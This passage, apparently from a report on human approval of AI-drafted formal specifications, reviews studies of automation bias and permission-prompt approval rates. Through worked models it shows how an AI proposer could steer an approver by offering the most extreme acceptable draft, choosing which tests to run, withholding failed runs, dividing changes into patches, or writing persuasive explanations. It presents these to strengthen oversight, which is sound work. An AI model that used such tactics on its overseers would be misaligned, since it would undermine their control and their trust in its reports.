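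ChatGPT helped with the inspection in this study but didn't write the requirements. *SpecSyn* (2026) reports a study in which people judged machine-written formal specifications. Seventeen graduate students, who had learned a verification tool for C programs in their courses, reviewed specifications for 14 functions. For each function, they rated a reference specification and the output of four automated methods on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated the specifications from the researchers' own system, which uses a language model, about as highly as the reference ones. Either these specifications were equally good, or the students couldn't see where they were worse. The ratings don't show which, because the researchers hadn't planted any faults for the students to find.

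Code review has better evidence, which suggests that AI changes where people look. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience, who wrote 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. Depending on the condition, they reviewed the code unaided, started from a review by ChatGPT (running on GPT-4), or started from a review that pointed out every planted problem, which the researchers had written but presented as automated.

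The developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised. They also concentrated on the places that the automated review mentioned, whereas developers without a review to start from commented on a much wider range of places in the code. Those who started from ChatGPT's review found a larger number of minor problems than the unaided group, but no more of the serious ones. Neither kind of automated review saved time or made the developers more confident, since they had to interpret each comment and check it against the code.

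This fits the account of attention above, but it doesn't show that the help did harm, because the developers found about as many serious problems with it as without it. The narrower search could do more harm with a specification, because a missing requirement has no line for a comment to point to, and reviewers who look only where the machine directs them are unlikely to find it. Developers may still prefer to work this way. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which developers generally preferred a tool that gave them an AI review at the start to one they could consult on demand. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how severe the change was.

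People may spend longer looking at code when they believe an AI wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) used eye tracking with 32 practitioners, who had up to ten minutes to review each of four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and rotated the labels, so that some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, barely changed.

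This seems to contradict automation bias, but the label could also have attracted attention because it highlighted the passage and gave participants more to look at by including the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Of the 32 participants, 14 used this prompt, some of them as a requirement to check the code against. That is a good habit, and approvers could also compare a formula with the original request. But Khojah and colleagues didn't measure how many planted faults people found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped. They also cite an earlier study by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers who thought a machine had written a patch looked less at the code and more at its tests. Approvers of formal specifications might similarly check whether the proof succeeded instead of reading the specification.

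### What an approval rate can show

Companies rarely publish how often people approve an AI's proposals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes code and runs commands on their computers, approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan is more like a specification than a single command is, so people may engage more with proposed specifications than with permission prompts. However, users can reject a sound plan because they want something different, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how many faults they catch.

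The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't checking, because the rate also depends on the quality of the proposals. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject only that one and approve the other 99.

Measuring the reviewers separately requires planting faults. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, a false approval rate of 86.4%. The share who caught it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This suggests that approval becomes a habit, although testers who got through many prompts may also have been less careful to begin with.

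If real users caught dangerous commands at the same rate and rejected nothing else, a rejection rate of 3% would mean that 22% of commands were dangerous. That is implausible, so most rejections in normal use are probably for other reasons. A low but steady rate of rejections therefore doesn't prove that an organisation's reviewers are catching faults.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, which it used to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automated check. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The comparison doesn't show how many harmless commands it would also have blocked, and testers with no real project at risk may have been less careful than users are. The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed (about 5%). If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16. A human approval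 added after an automated check can therefore catch an even smaller share of the remaining dangerous commands than the human catch rate suggests.

Even the planted command doesn't show that the testers deferred to the AI. They might have approved the same command from a colleague, or simply not read it. To isolate deference, researchers would give reviewers the same specifications, some with planted faults, and decide at random whether to attribute each one to an AI or to a human expert. They would then calculate

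$$\Delta=P(\text{approve}\mid\text{faulty, AI})-P(\text{approve}\mid\text{faulty, human})$$

A positive $\Delta$ would mean that reviewers accept more faulty specifications because they think an AI wrote them. The researchers should calculate the same difference for adequate specifications. If that difference is just as large, reviewers are more lenient towards AI proposals in general, which also saves some good ones from rejection. This comparison tests only the effect of the label. To measure the effect of seeing a draft at all, another group could write down what the specification must guarantee before seeing any proposal.

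Khojah and colleagues came close to such an experiment. They rotated labels over the same code and planted faults in it, so counting the faults people reported would have provided much of the missing evidence.

### When people reject sound advice

People can also rely on machines too little. Human factors researchers call this *disuse*, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause it. Even a modest rate of false alarms can be enough. Suppose an AI checker examines 1,000 clauses, ten of which are faulty. It flags nine of the faulty clauses and 10% of the sound ones, which makes 99 false alarms, so only one warning in 12 is real. A reviewer who has looked into twenty warnings and found one or two faults may well start to dismiss the rest, and would then miss most of the nine faults the checker found.

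The effect of wrongly rejecting machine output depends on what the reviewer rejects. Dismissing a sound warning raises the false approval rate, just as automation bias does. Rejecting a sound draft mainly wastes time, but it can also reduce safety if someone hurriedly writes a worse replacement. Goddard and colleagues note that most research on clinical decision support finds that people perform better overall with it, despite the new errors it introduces. Telling approvers to distrust everything an AI proposes would therefore give up real benefits.

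Automation bias probably dominates when a machine is usually right and its faults are hard to see, while disuse probably dominates when most of its warnings are false. Both can affect the same person. Our nurse could approve the AI's drafts too readily because she has hardly ever found a fault in one, and ignore a second AI's warnings about the drafts because most of its earlier warnings were false.

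### The duty in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Providers must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override the output.

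Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed this duty, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and the safety of critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The duty will probably do little for people who approve specifications. It covers oversight of high-risk systems in use, but an approver works earlier, often with a drafting tool that may not itself count as high-risk. It also requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias, and sets no limit on how many faulty outputs they may accept. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions don't prevent automation bias, a provider could meet this requirement with a warning that has little effect. The Act is stricter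 about systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

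## Control over the options and evidence an approver sees

The proposer decides which draft an approver sees and often which tests come with it. An approver who reads every formula correctly and feels no urge to defer to a machine could therefore still approve something other than what she would have chosen. Economic models show that this control benefits the proposer even when the approver is perfectly rational and hears only true statements. Real approvers also react to wording, defaults and first drafts, although some of these effects are much weaker than commonly believed.

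### A single draft to accept or reject

In Oregon in the 1970s, a school board that wanted to spend more than a statutory amount had to put its budget to a vote. Voters could accept or reject the budget, and if they rejected it, the schools could spend only the statutory amount. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models votes of this kind and shows that whoever writes the only proposal, the "agenda setter", can get far more than the voters would choose for themselves.

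An AI proposer has the same power when its draft is the only one. Suppose a hospital has to decide how freely an infusion pump may change doses without asking a nurse. On a scale of freedom, the current rule, under which a nurse confirms every change, is at 0. The approver's ideal is 4, and she likes an option less the further it is from 4 in either direction. The proposer prefers 10. She would reject 10, because the current rule is closer to her ideal, but she would accept anything up to 8, which is exactly as far from 4 as 0 is. The proposer therefore offers 8 and gets it. In general, if her ideal is $a$ and the status quo $s$ lies below it, the highest offer she accepts is

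$$2a-s$$

At 8, she is no better off than if the proposer had never drafted anything, even though the proposer hasn't lied to her and she has made no mistake.

A proposer that wanted only approval would offer 4, the safest choice. The result therefore depends on the proposer also preferring some specifications to others, but this needn't involve bad faith. Romer and Rosenthal's typical setter is a school superintendent who may sincerely believe that the community needs more spending. An AI proposer might favour loose limits because they are easier to prove things about.

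The worse the status quo is for the approver, the more the proposer can get. If the current rule were at 2, the approver would accept only up to 6, and if it were at 4, she would accept no change at all. Romer and Rosenthal conclude from this that most voters can be better off when the setter may impose some taxes without asking them. Similarly, if a modest specification at 2 came into force automatically, the approver would have no say in that change, but the outcome would be 6 instead of 8, which is closer to her ideal. A proposer has the most power when rejection would leave the hospital without a working pump.

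In the model, the proposer knows exactly what the approver would accept, there is only one vote, and everyone understands what each option does. If the proposer were unsure of the approver's ideal, it would have to offer less than 8 to be safe, so better information about her would let it get more. An approver who could reject 8 and wait for another draft would be under less pressure to accept it. One who could edit the draft would change 8 to 4, but she would have to write formal text, which many clinicians can't do.

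Competition can also bring the outcome closer to 4. If a rival proposer's objective is for its own draft to win, it can offer 7, the original proposer can reply with 6, and so on until one of them offers 4. But if two copies of the same model both have the objective of reaching 10, regardless of whose draft wins, they have no reason to undercut each other. Using several proposers as a safeguard therefore works only if their objectives differ.

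### Choosing which tests to run

A proposer can also influence approval through its choice of evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who decides what to investigate and must then report the result honestly to a judge. The judge is rational and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win a conviction. The prosecutor can still double the conviction rate compared with an investigation that reveals the whole truth.

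Their numbers work just as well for specifications. Suppose 30% of drafts are adequate, and an approver who considers both kinds of error equally bad approves a draft when she is at least 50% confident in it. Without any evidence, she rejects every draft. If a perfect test came with each draft, she would approve 30%. Now let the proposer choose a test that passes every adequate draft and a share $x$ of faulty ones. She approves a draft that passes if

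$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7x}\ge0.5$$

which holds as long as $x$ is at most $3/7$. With $x=3/7$, the test passes $0.3+0.7\times3/7=60\%$ of all drafts. She approves them all, and half of them are faulty.

The test doesn't help her. If she rejected every draft, she would be right about 70% of them. With the test, she is right about the 40% she rejects and half of the 60% she approves, which is also 70%.

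The proposer can build such a test just by choosing which faults to look for. Suppose that four of seven faulty dose limits allow too much within a single clock hour, while the other three allow too much only around the top of the hour. Simulated deliveries that all start on the hour would catch only the first four. A draft with any of the other three limits would pass, and the proposer could truthfully say that it passed every test.

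The approver can limit the damage by demanding more confidence. If she needs confidence $t$ and a share $\mu$ of drafts is adequate, the proposer can win approval for at most a share $\mu/t$ of drafts, as long as $\mu$ is below $t$. With $\mu=0.3$, the proposer's best test has these results:

| Confidence she needs | Faulty drafts that pass | Drafts she approves | Faulty share of what she approves |
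|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 14% | 40% | 25% |
| 90% | 4.8% | 33% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 30.3% | 1% |

If approving a faulty dose limit is 99 times as bad as rejecting an adequate one, the approver should be 99% confident that a limit is adequate before approving it. The proposer can then do very little to get a faulty limit approved by choosing which tests to run. Selective testing is therefore more of a problem for specifications where approvers consider a mistaken approval less serious.

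All of this assumes that the approver knows how the test works. If she doesn't know that every simulated delivery starts on the hour, she may take a pass for much stronger evidence than it is. The model also assumes that the proposer can't hide results. If a randomised test passes a faulty draft 20% of the time, a proposer that can run it ten times in private will get at least one pass to report for 89% of faulty drafts. A rational approver who knows that failures can stay private will give a single pass little weight, and one who knows that the proposer is withholding a result should assume it is a bad one. In practice, she may not know that the other nine runs took place.

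A proposer also needs to know how much confidence the approver requires. Robertson extended the model to a judge who minds a wrongful conviction more than she values a just verdict. The prosecutor can gain even if she minds it extremely, but only if he doesn't underestimate how much. In the example above, if the proposer designs its test for an approver who needs 50% confidence and she actually needs 60%, a pass doesn't convince her and she rejects everything. If it designs for 60% and she needs only 50%, it wins approval for 50% of drafts instead of 60%, a much smaller loss. A proposer that is unsure about its approver should therefore choose a stricter test, and a better model of the approver lets it relax that test.

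A proposer can't learn everything it needs from a record of past approvals. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows that the judge convicts 40% of defendants but not how many are guilty. If earlier prosecutors all used the best possible investigation, only 20% of defendants are guilty. But the figure could also be close to 70%, if everyone convicted was guilty and so were almost half of those acquitted. Similarly, an approval log shows how many drafts passed but not how many were adequate, so a proposer with only the log can't calculate the best test.

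After a pass, the approver is exactly 50% confident that the draft is adequate, so a competitor that wants it to fail can make her reject it with even slightly unfavourable evidence. As long as she is unsure, either the proposer or the competitor can gain from another test. If tests take no effort or resources, testing will continue until she knows whether the draft is adequate. A competitor that also wants the draft to pass has no reason to run these tests.

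### Formal and real authority

An approver can have the final say but little control over the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out what the available projects are worth. The superior picks the project she prefers if she succeeds, but otherwise does best to approve whatever the subordinate recommends, because she might pick something worse by herself.

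For specifications, the superior is the approver and the subordinate is the proposer. Let $r$ be the probability that she comes to understand the options and $e$ the probability that the proposer does. The best option is worth $B$ to her, and the proposer's favourite is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

$$rB+(1-r)\,e\,\alpha B$$

If the proposer always understands the options and the approver understands them only 20% of the time, the proposer effectively makes 80% of the decisions, even though the approver could overrule every one.

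The approver also has less reason to study the options when the proposer's preferences are close to hers. Each unit of $r$ is worth $(1-e\alpha)B$ to her. With $e=1$, this is $0.3B$ if $\alpha$ is 0.7 and $0.05B$ if $\alpha$ is 0.95. A rational approver will therefore put less effort into understanding drafts as $\alpha$ rises, which hands more real authority to the proposer. This is fine while $\alpha$ stays high, but if $\alpha$ falls, she may not notice for some time.

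Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, including an overloaded superior, urgent decisions, and several superiors who must all agree before they can intervene. They also note that external members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the thesis is finished usually have to accept it. An approver who first sees a specification when the pump is ready to ship is in much the same position.

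In their model, giving subordinates more real authority also has the advantage that they put more effort into proposals, because their boss is less likely to overrule them. This is probably a weak reason to give real authority to an AI proposer, which will draft as many specifications as anyone asks for.

Aghion and Tirole's basic model assumes that following the subordinate's advice is better on average than doing nothing. For a dose limit, where one fault can kill a patient, that is true only if the proposer is very reliable. Otherwise, an approver who doesn't understand a draft should reject it. The model also has only one subordinate. With a second proposer who has different preferences, the approver could see where the two disagree and look there first, but she would still have to understand the options to choose between them.

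### Different words for the same option

These three models assume that approvers care only about what an option does. People's choices can also change when the same option is described in different words or against a different reference point, an effect called *framing*. In the best-known experiment, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), students chose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One programme had a certain result, and the other was a gamble with the same average result. The certain programme was chosen by 72% of students when it was described as saving 200 people, and by 22% of another group when it was described as leaving 400 people to die.

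Later studies confirmed the effect but suggest it is about half as large. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of similar problems in which 63% chose the certain option when the wording emphasised gains and 41% when it emphasised losses. A more recent study varied many details of the task and found an average gap of about 26 percentage points.

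Researchers often express such effects as $d$, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Kühberger's first meta-analysis, in 1998, found a $d$ of 0.31. Averages of published studies can overstate $d$ because journals prefer significant results, but later estimates that addressed this bias were higher. An extended version of the meta-analysis in 2018, which corrected for the bias, found 0.52, and a large replication project that counted every result found 0.60.

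This evidence is about choosing between a certain and a risky option. Approvers more often judge a single number, such as a failure rate, and Kühberger found less evidence on that, though most of it was positive. For persuasive messages that emphasise gains or losses, earlier meta-analyses found a $d$ of only about 0.10. In one version of the disease problem, the framing effect disappeared when the description of the certain option mentioned both the people saved and the people who would die.

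Splitting a decision into parts can also change what people choose. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices on the same page. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better at the same odds. When another group saw the pairs already combined, all 86 people chose the better one.

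When a specification arrives as a series of patches, each patch could look like the better choice by itself even if the approver would reject the combination. A proposer that describes every patch accurately therefore still has some influence over the result if it decides how to divide the specification.

### One risk limit in three wordings

Suppose a group of hospitals gives 50,000 infusions a year, and 2 in 10,000 currently end in an overdose. Half of these overdoses come from sensor faults and half from motor faults. A draft specification requires that

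$$P(\text{overdose in one infusion})\le10^{-4}$$

and the new pump meets this limit exactly, by preventing all overdoses from sensor faults and none from motor faults. The proposer could truthfully describe the result in any of these ways:

- 99.99% of infusions will be free of overdoses.
- About five patients a year will receive an overdose.
- The new pump completely eliminates overdoses from sensor faults.

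The figure of five a year is $50{,}000\times10^{-4}$. If infusions are independent, the chance of a whole year without an overdose is about $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. An approver who reads "99.99%" could easily miss that at least one overdose in the group is almost certain each year.

The wording about sensor faults is also attractive because it describes the complete removal of one risk. Tversky and Kahneman describe an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that cut the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine more attractive when it was described as fully protecting against one of two equally common strains than as protecting in half of all cases. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people value removing a risk more than reducing it by the same amount, and that naming one risk can make a reduction look like a removal. In the pump example, the wording leaves out the motor faults,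 which cause all of the remaining overdoses.

Nobody appears to have tested these three sentences on approvers, but the evidence suggests that the one about five patients would get the fewest approvals. Stakeholders deliberating over acceptable risk could settle on a different limit depending on which sentence they read first. The formula is the same in each case, but it doesn't include the number of infusions, so an approver can't work out the yearly total from the formal text alone.

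### Defaults, first drafts and order

A default is the option that takes effect if nobody changes it, such as a tolerance the proposer has already filled in. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* puts the average effect of defaults at a $d$ of 0.58. This is about as large as the framing effect, but the estimate comes from only 14 results and has an uncertainty range of 0.17 to 1.00.

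Correcting for publication bias makes a large difference to the evidence on nudges, which change how people encounter their options without removing any. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) re-analysed a large meta-analysis of nudges. Defaults belong to the category of nudges that change the structure of the choice.

| Type of nudge | Average $d$ before correction | After correction |
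|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Structure of the choice | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The corrected figure for structure ranges from 0 to 0.43, so defaults could still have a moderate effect. It was 0.23 when Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study. They also found that effects varied a lot, so some nudges may work well even if the average is close to zero. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, likewise argue that researchers should work out when nudges help. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a particular default would do in a review tool.

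*Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) summarises evidence that nudges work about equally well whether or not people know about them, and that they work better when people already wanted the option. So a form with 20 ml filled in shouldn't change the mind of a clinician who knows she wants a limit of 10 ml. It is harder to predict what she would do about a pre-filled sensor tolerance if she had no opinion on it.

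First drafts may have a similar effect through *anchoring*, the tendency for an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) calls anchoring one of the most robust and widely replicated findings in research on human decisions. If the draft gives 20 ml, a reviewer who would have written 10 may settle on 15 and feel that she has been strict. Most of this research concerns numerical estimates, but a draft may also influence the structure of a specification. If it has no alarm requirement, the reviewer has no wrong number to correct, but the omission may still shape her idea of what belongs in the document.

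Making an initial judgement before seeing an AI's answer doesn't fully protect people from its influence. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in 33% of cases when the AI disagreed, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. This made their own judgements more biased, though changing one's mind is sensible when the other party is usually right.

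When several people comment on a draft, the order of their comments can matter. *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning* (2025) measured how strongly the first review of a scientific paper influenced the final decision. The weight of the first review was 0.193 for human committees and 0.255 for GPT-4o. Every review should carry some weight, so the comparison is more informative than either number alone. It suggests that an AI summarising reviewers' comments for the approver could give too much weight to the first comment, and whoever arranges the comments could exploit this.

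### AI drafts and suggestions that shift choices

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social questions while an AI suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had biased the suggestions towards one side. In a survey afterwards, the participants' attitudes had moved towards the AI's position, and most hadn't noticed the bias.

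The final version of the study appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions changed attitudes more than ready-made arguments did, and warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the change. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who didn't accept the suggested text. This figure comes from a news summary, so it is less certain than the direction of the effect.

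*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Writers using an opinionated assistant stopped searching their memory for ideas and instead evaluated and developed the AI's. This is worrying for tools in which people and AI write specifications together, because the people are supposed to contribute knowledge the AI doesn't have. For example, a nurse who only reacts to suggestions may never mention that patients sometimes lie on the tubing.

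AI writing help can also distort a request before the proposer drafts anything. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) used 2.9 million ratings of 10,008 paragraphs to examine how such help changes the opinions readers attribute to a writer. If a clinician lets an AI assistant polish her request, the drafting model may receive a slightly different request from the one she meant, and a faithful formalisation would preserve the difference.

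Short descriptions can shift choices strongly when there is no right answer. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025) reports an experiment in which people chose traits for men and women after reading character descriptions by GPT-3.5. Descriptions that reinforced gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped, and descriptions that challenged stereotypes reversed the bias. The effect was very large, but participants had nothing to lose by going along with the AI. An approver has more reason to resist, at least on questions where she can tell that something is at stake.

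Lists of options give a proposer the agenda-setting power that Romer and Rosenthal described, in a less visible form. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) points out that a language model creates a short list on the spot, unlike a shop, whose shelves anyone can inspect. People can study the omissions only by collecting many of the model's answers. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compares people's choices with those AI agents made from the same full lists, and reports that using agents made choices less distinctive and less diverse. If several hospitals ask the same model for three candidate specifications, they may all receive much the same three, and an unusual option that would suit one of them may never appear.

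The best evidence against a strong effect comes from a study with real money. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would donate to a malaria charity if they won. The 572 people in the final sample discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, another person or nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither the AI's nor the human's advice changed how much they gave.

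The difference may come from how settled people's preferences were. Most people know roughly how much of their own money they want to keep, but they can easily be unsure whether twelve faces look more happy than sad. A clinician probably has firm views on the maximum dose and hardly any on the sensor tolerance in the world model, so a proposer could influence the tolerance more easily. A wrong tolerance can also lead to an overdose, as in the earlier example of a sensor with a 10% error.

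## Explanations and plain-language translations of formal text

Most approvers will rely on the explanation that comes with a draft, because they can't read the formula or don't have time to study thousands of lines of formal text. Once they approve the draft, the formula takes effect and the verifier checks the pump against it. But nothing in this process checks the explanation, which is the text people agreed to.

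### What the approver agrees to

As before, write $S$ for the behaviours that the specification accepts and $R$ for those that people would accept. Validation should establish that $S\subseteq R$. An approver who can't read the formula has to get there through the explanation. If $X$ is the set of behaviours that she takes the explanation to allow, she needs

$$S\subseteq X\qquad\text{and}\qquad X\subseteq R$$

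The approver can judge well whether everything the explanation allows meets her needs ($X\subseteq R$), because she is comparing a sentence in her own language with her own needs. To know whether the explanation covers everything the formal specification allows ($S\subseteq X$), she depends on whoever wrote the explanation.

Suppose the explanation of the clock-hour draft is "capped at 10 ml an hour", and she takes this to mean in any 60 minutes. Then $X$ contains only safe deliveries, and she is right to approve of the limit as she understands it. But $S$ also contains the delivery of 20 ml between 13:50 and 14:10, which isn't in $X$. The phrase describes the safe formula equally well, so her approval is no evidence of which formula she was given.

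$X$ also depends on the reader. Only the approver knows what she took the explanation to mean, just as only the user knows which reading of an ambiguous request is intended. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) also makes the point about users.

### Lost distinctions, omissions and persuasion

The translation "capped at 10 ml an hour" omits when each hour starts, which the formula specifies exactly. Someone who compares the two texts can find this fault if they notice that the sentence would also fit a different formula.

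An explanation can also be accurate but omit what matters. "From each full hour to the next, the pump delivers at most 10 ml" exactly translates the clock-hour formula. But it doesn't mention that a patient could receive 20 ml in 20 minutes, and a nurse may not work that out. Comparing the sentence with the formula won't reveal a problem, because they match. An explanation could also describe the dose limit perfectly but leave out that the proof assumes a sensor accurate to 2%. Every explanation has to omit something, or it would be as long as the specification, so its author has to judge what the approver needs to know.

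The proposer may instead write the explanation to persuade. It could say that resetting the limit on the hour matches how the ward records fluids, makes audits simple and has allowed a complete proof. These claims might all be true without giving any reason to think that the limit protects patients. *Artificial Influence* (2023) notes that an AI system can write many candidate responses and select the most persuasive, much as a politician might choose among drafts from several speechwriters.

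These failures need different remedies. A better translator would preserve the lost distinction but wouldn't supply the missing consequence. A persuasive explanation may contain no error for a checker to find, and the same phrases could accompany a correct formula.

### Translating the formula back into English

To check whether a translation has lost something, researchers often translate the formal text back into plain language and compare the result with the original request. In Amster and colleagues' tool, one model describes the formal text in English without seeing the request, and a second model compares this description with the request.

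In one of their examples, the request is to remove the front element of an array (a list of items), and the formal text requires

$$a[0\,..\,n-1]=c$$

where $n$ is the length of the array $a$ and $c$ is the result. The notation includes position 0 and excludes position $n-1$, so $c$ contains everything except the last element. The first model described it that way, and the second noticed that the program would remove the wrong end.

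Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal texts in four formal languages. When they let the first model see the request, the share of mismatches that the tool caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points. A model that knows what the text is supposed to mean tends to describe that meaning, even when the text means something else. The proposer always knows the request, which is one argument for having a separate system write the explanation.

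The tool was also more accurate overall than a single model that saw both texts and had the same guidance on what to look for, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. For Dafny programs, the tool's false approval rate was 5.5%, compared with 7.7% for the single model. For theorem statements in Lean, however, the tool's false approval rate was higher, at 11.6% compared with 4.1%, though it also accepted more of the faithful statements, roughly 87% compared with 70%. An approver of dose limits may well prefer the checker that misses fewer faults, even if it raises more false alarms.

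The advantage may also disappear as models improve. When Amster and colleagues used Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a single call with the guidance did about as well as their two-step version. The faults in their test were also artificial, and in two of the four languages most of them negated the correct statement. In *Mathesis* (2025), an earlier study they cite, direct comparison clearly beat back-translation on hand-labelled mistakes from real model output. That study used an older model, but its faults were closer to those an approver would face.

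### Why a round trip can miss a shared ambiguity

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) add another step in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. A model translates a rule into a formula, the formula into English, and the English into a second formula. A solver, a program that can decide exactly whether two formulas are equivalent, then compares them. If they aren't equivalent, at least one translation has changed the meaning.

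The team applied this to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. On the first attempt, the formulas agreed for 45% to 67% of rules, depending on the model and the area of law. Up to three rounds of diagnosis and repair raised agreement to between 79% and 86%.

Agreement was useful but far from conclusive evidence that a formula was faithful. One of the researchers, who hadn't seen the solver's verdicts, judged 13 of the 14 passing formulas to be faithful, compared with 8 of the 11 failing ones. An automated comparison of the original English with the back-translation found that the two contradicted each other or seemed unrelated for about 15% of passing rules. This measure is noisy, but it was about 15% both before and after repairs, so repeated attempts to pass the check didn't make a pass noticeably less reliable.

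Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the solver can't detect an error that affects both formulas in the same way. If the first translation drops a requirement for an alarm, the English version won't mention it, and the second formula will omit it too. The solver then correctly reports that the formulas are equivalent. Comparing the English version with the original request could still reveal the missing alarm.

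With a shared ambiguity, even that comparison fails. Suppose the translations go as follows:

- Request: at most 10 ml an hour.
- First formula: at most 10 ml in each clock hour.
- English version: at most 10 ml an hour.
- Second formula: at most 10 ml in each clock hour.

The two English texts are identical and so are the two formulas, but the nurse meant any 60-minute period. Suppose a model interprets "an hour" as a clock hour with probability $p$, independently each time, and always translates the formula back as "an hour". If its first formula is faulty, the check passes with probability $p$. The check therefore catches half of the faulty formulas from a model that makes this mistake half the time, but only a tenth of those from a model that makes it 90% of the time. Because the check measures how consistently the model translates, it is least likely to catch the misreadings the model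 makes most often.

Using a different model for the second formula helps only if it reads the phrase differently, and models that learned from similar text may read it the same way. A more precise English version, such as "at most 10 ml in each clock hour", would help more because the nurse could object if that reading is wrong. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) compares the request and the back-translation clause by clause in both directions, which should make a missing requirement easier to find. But this comparison finds no difference when both texts contain the same ambiguous clause.

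### Whether explanations improve judgement

A faithful explanation is useful to an approver only if it helps her tell good drafts from bad ones. The early studies that seemed to show AI explanations improving people's decisions usually used an AI that was more accurate than the people. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, even if they hadn't understood the explanation.

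*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Its 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. In some conditions they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, and in others they also saw an explanation.

The explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the answer was right and harmed them when it was wrong. The book reviews didn't show this pattern, possibly because people could spot the AI's mistakes there more easily.

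The logic questions are the task most similar to explaining a formula. Their explanations were short written arguments based on a test preparation book. The book explained only the correct answers, so one of the researchers wrote an argument for each wrong answer in the same tone. A language model can also write a sensible-sounding explanation for a faulty draft, so such an explanation may be weak evidence that the draft is correct.

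Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make checking easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured how often people accepted its wrong suggestions, which is a false approval rate.

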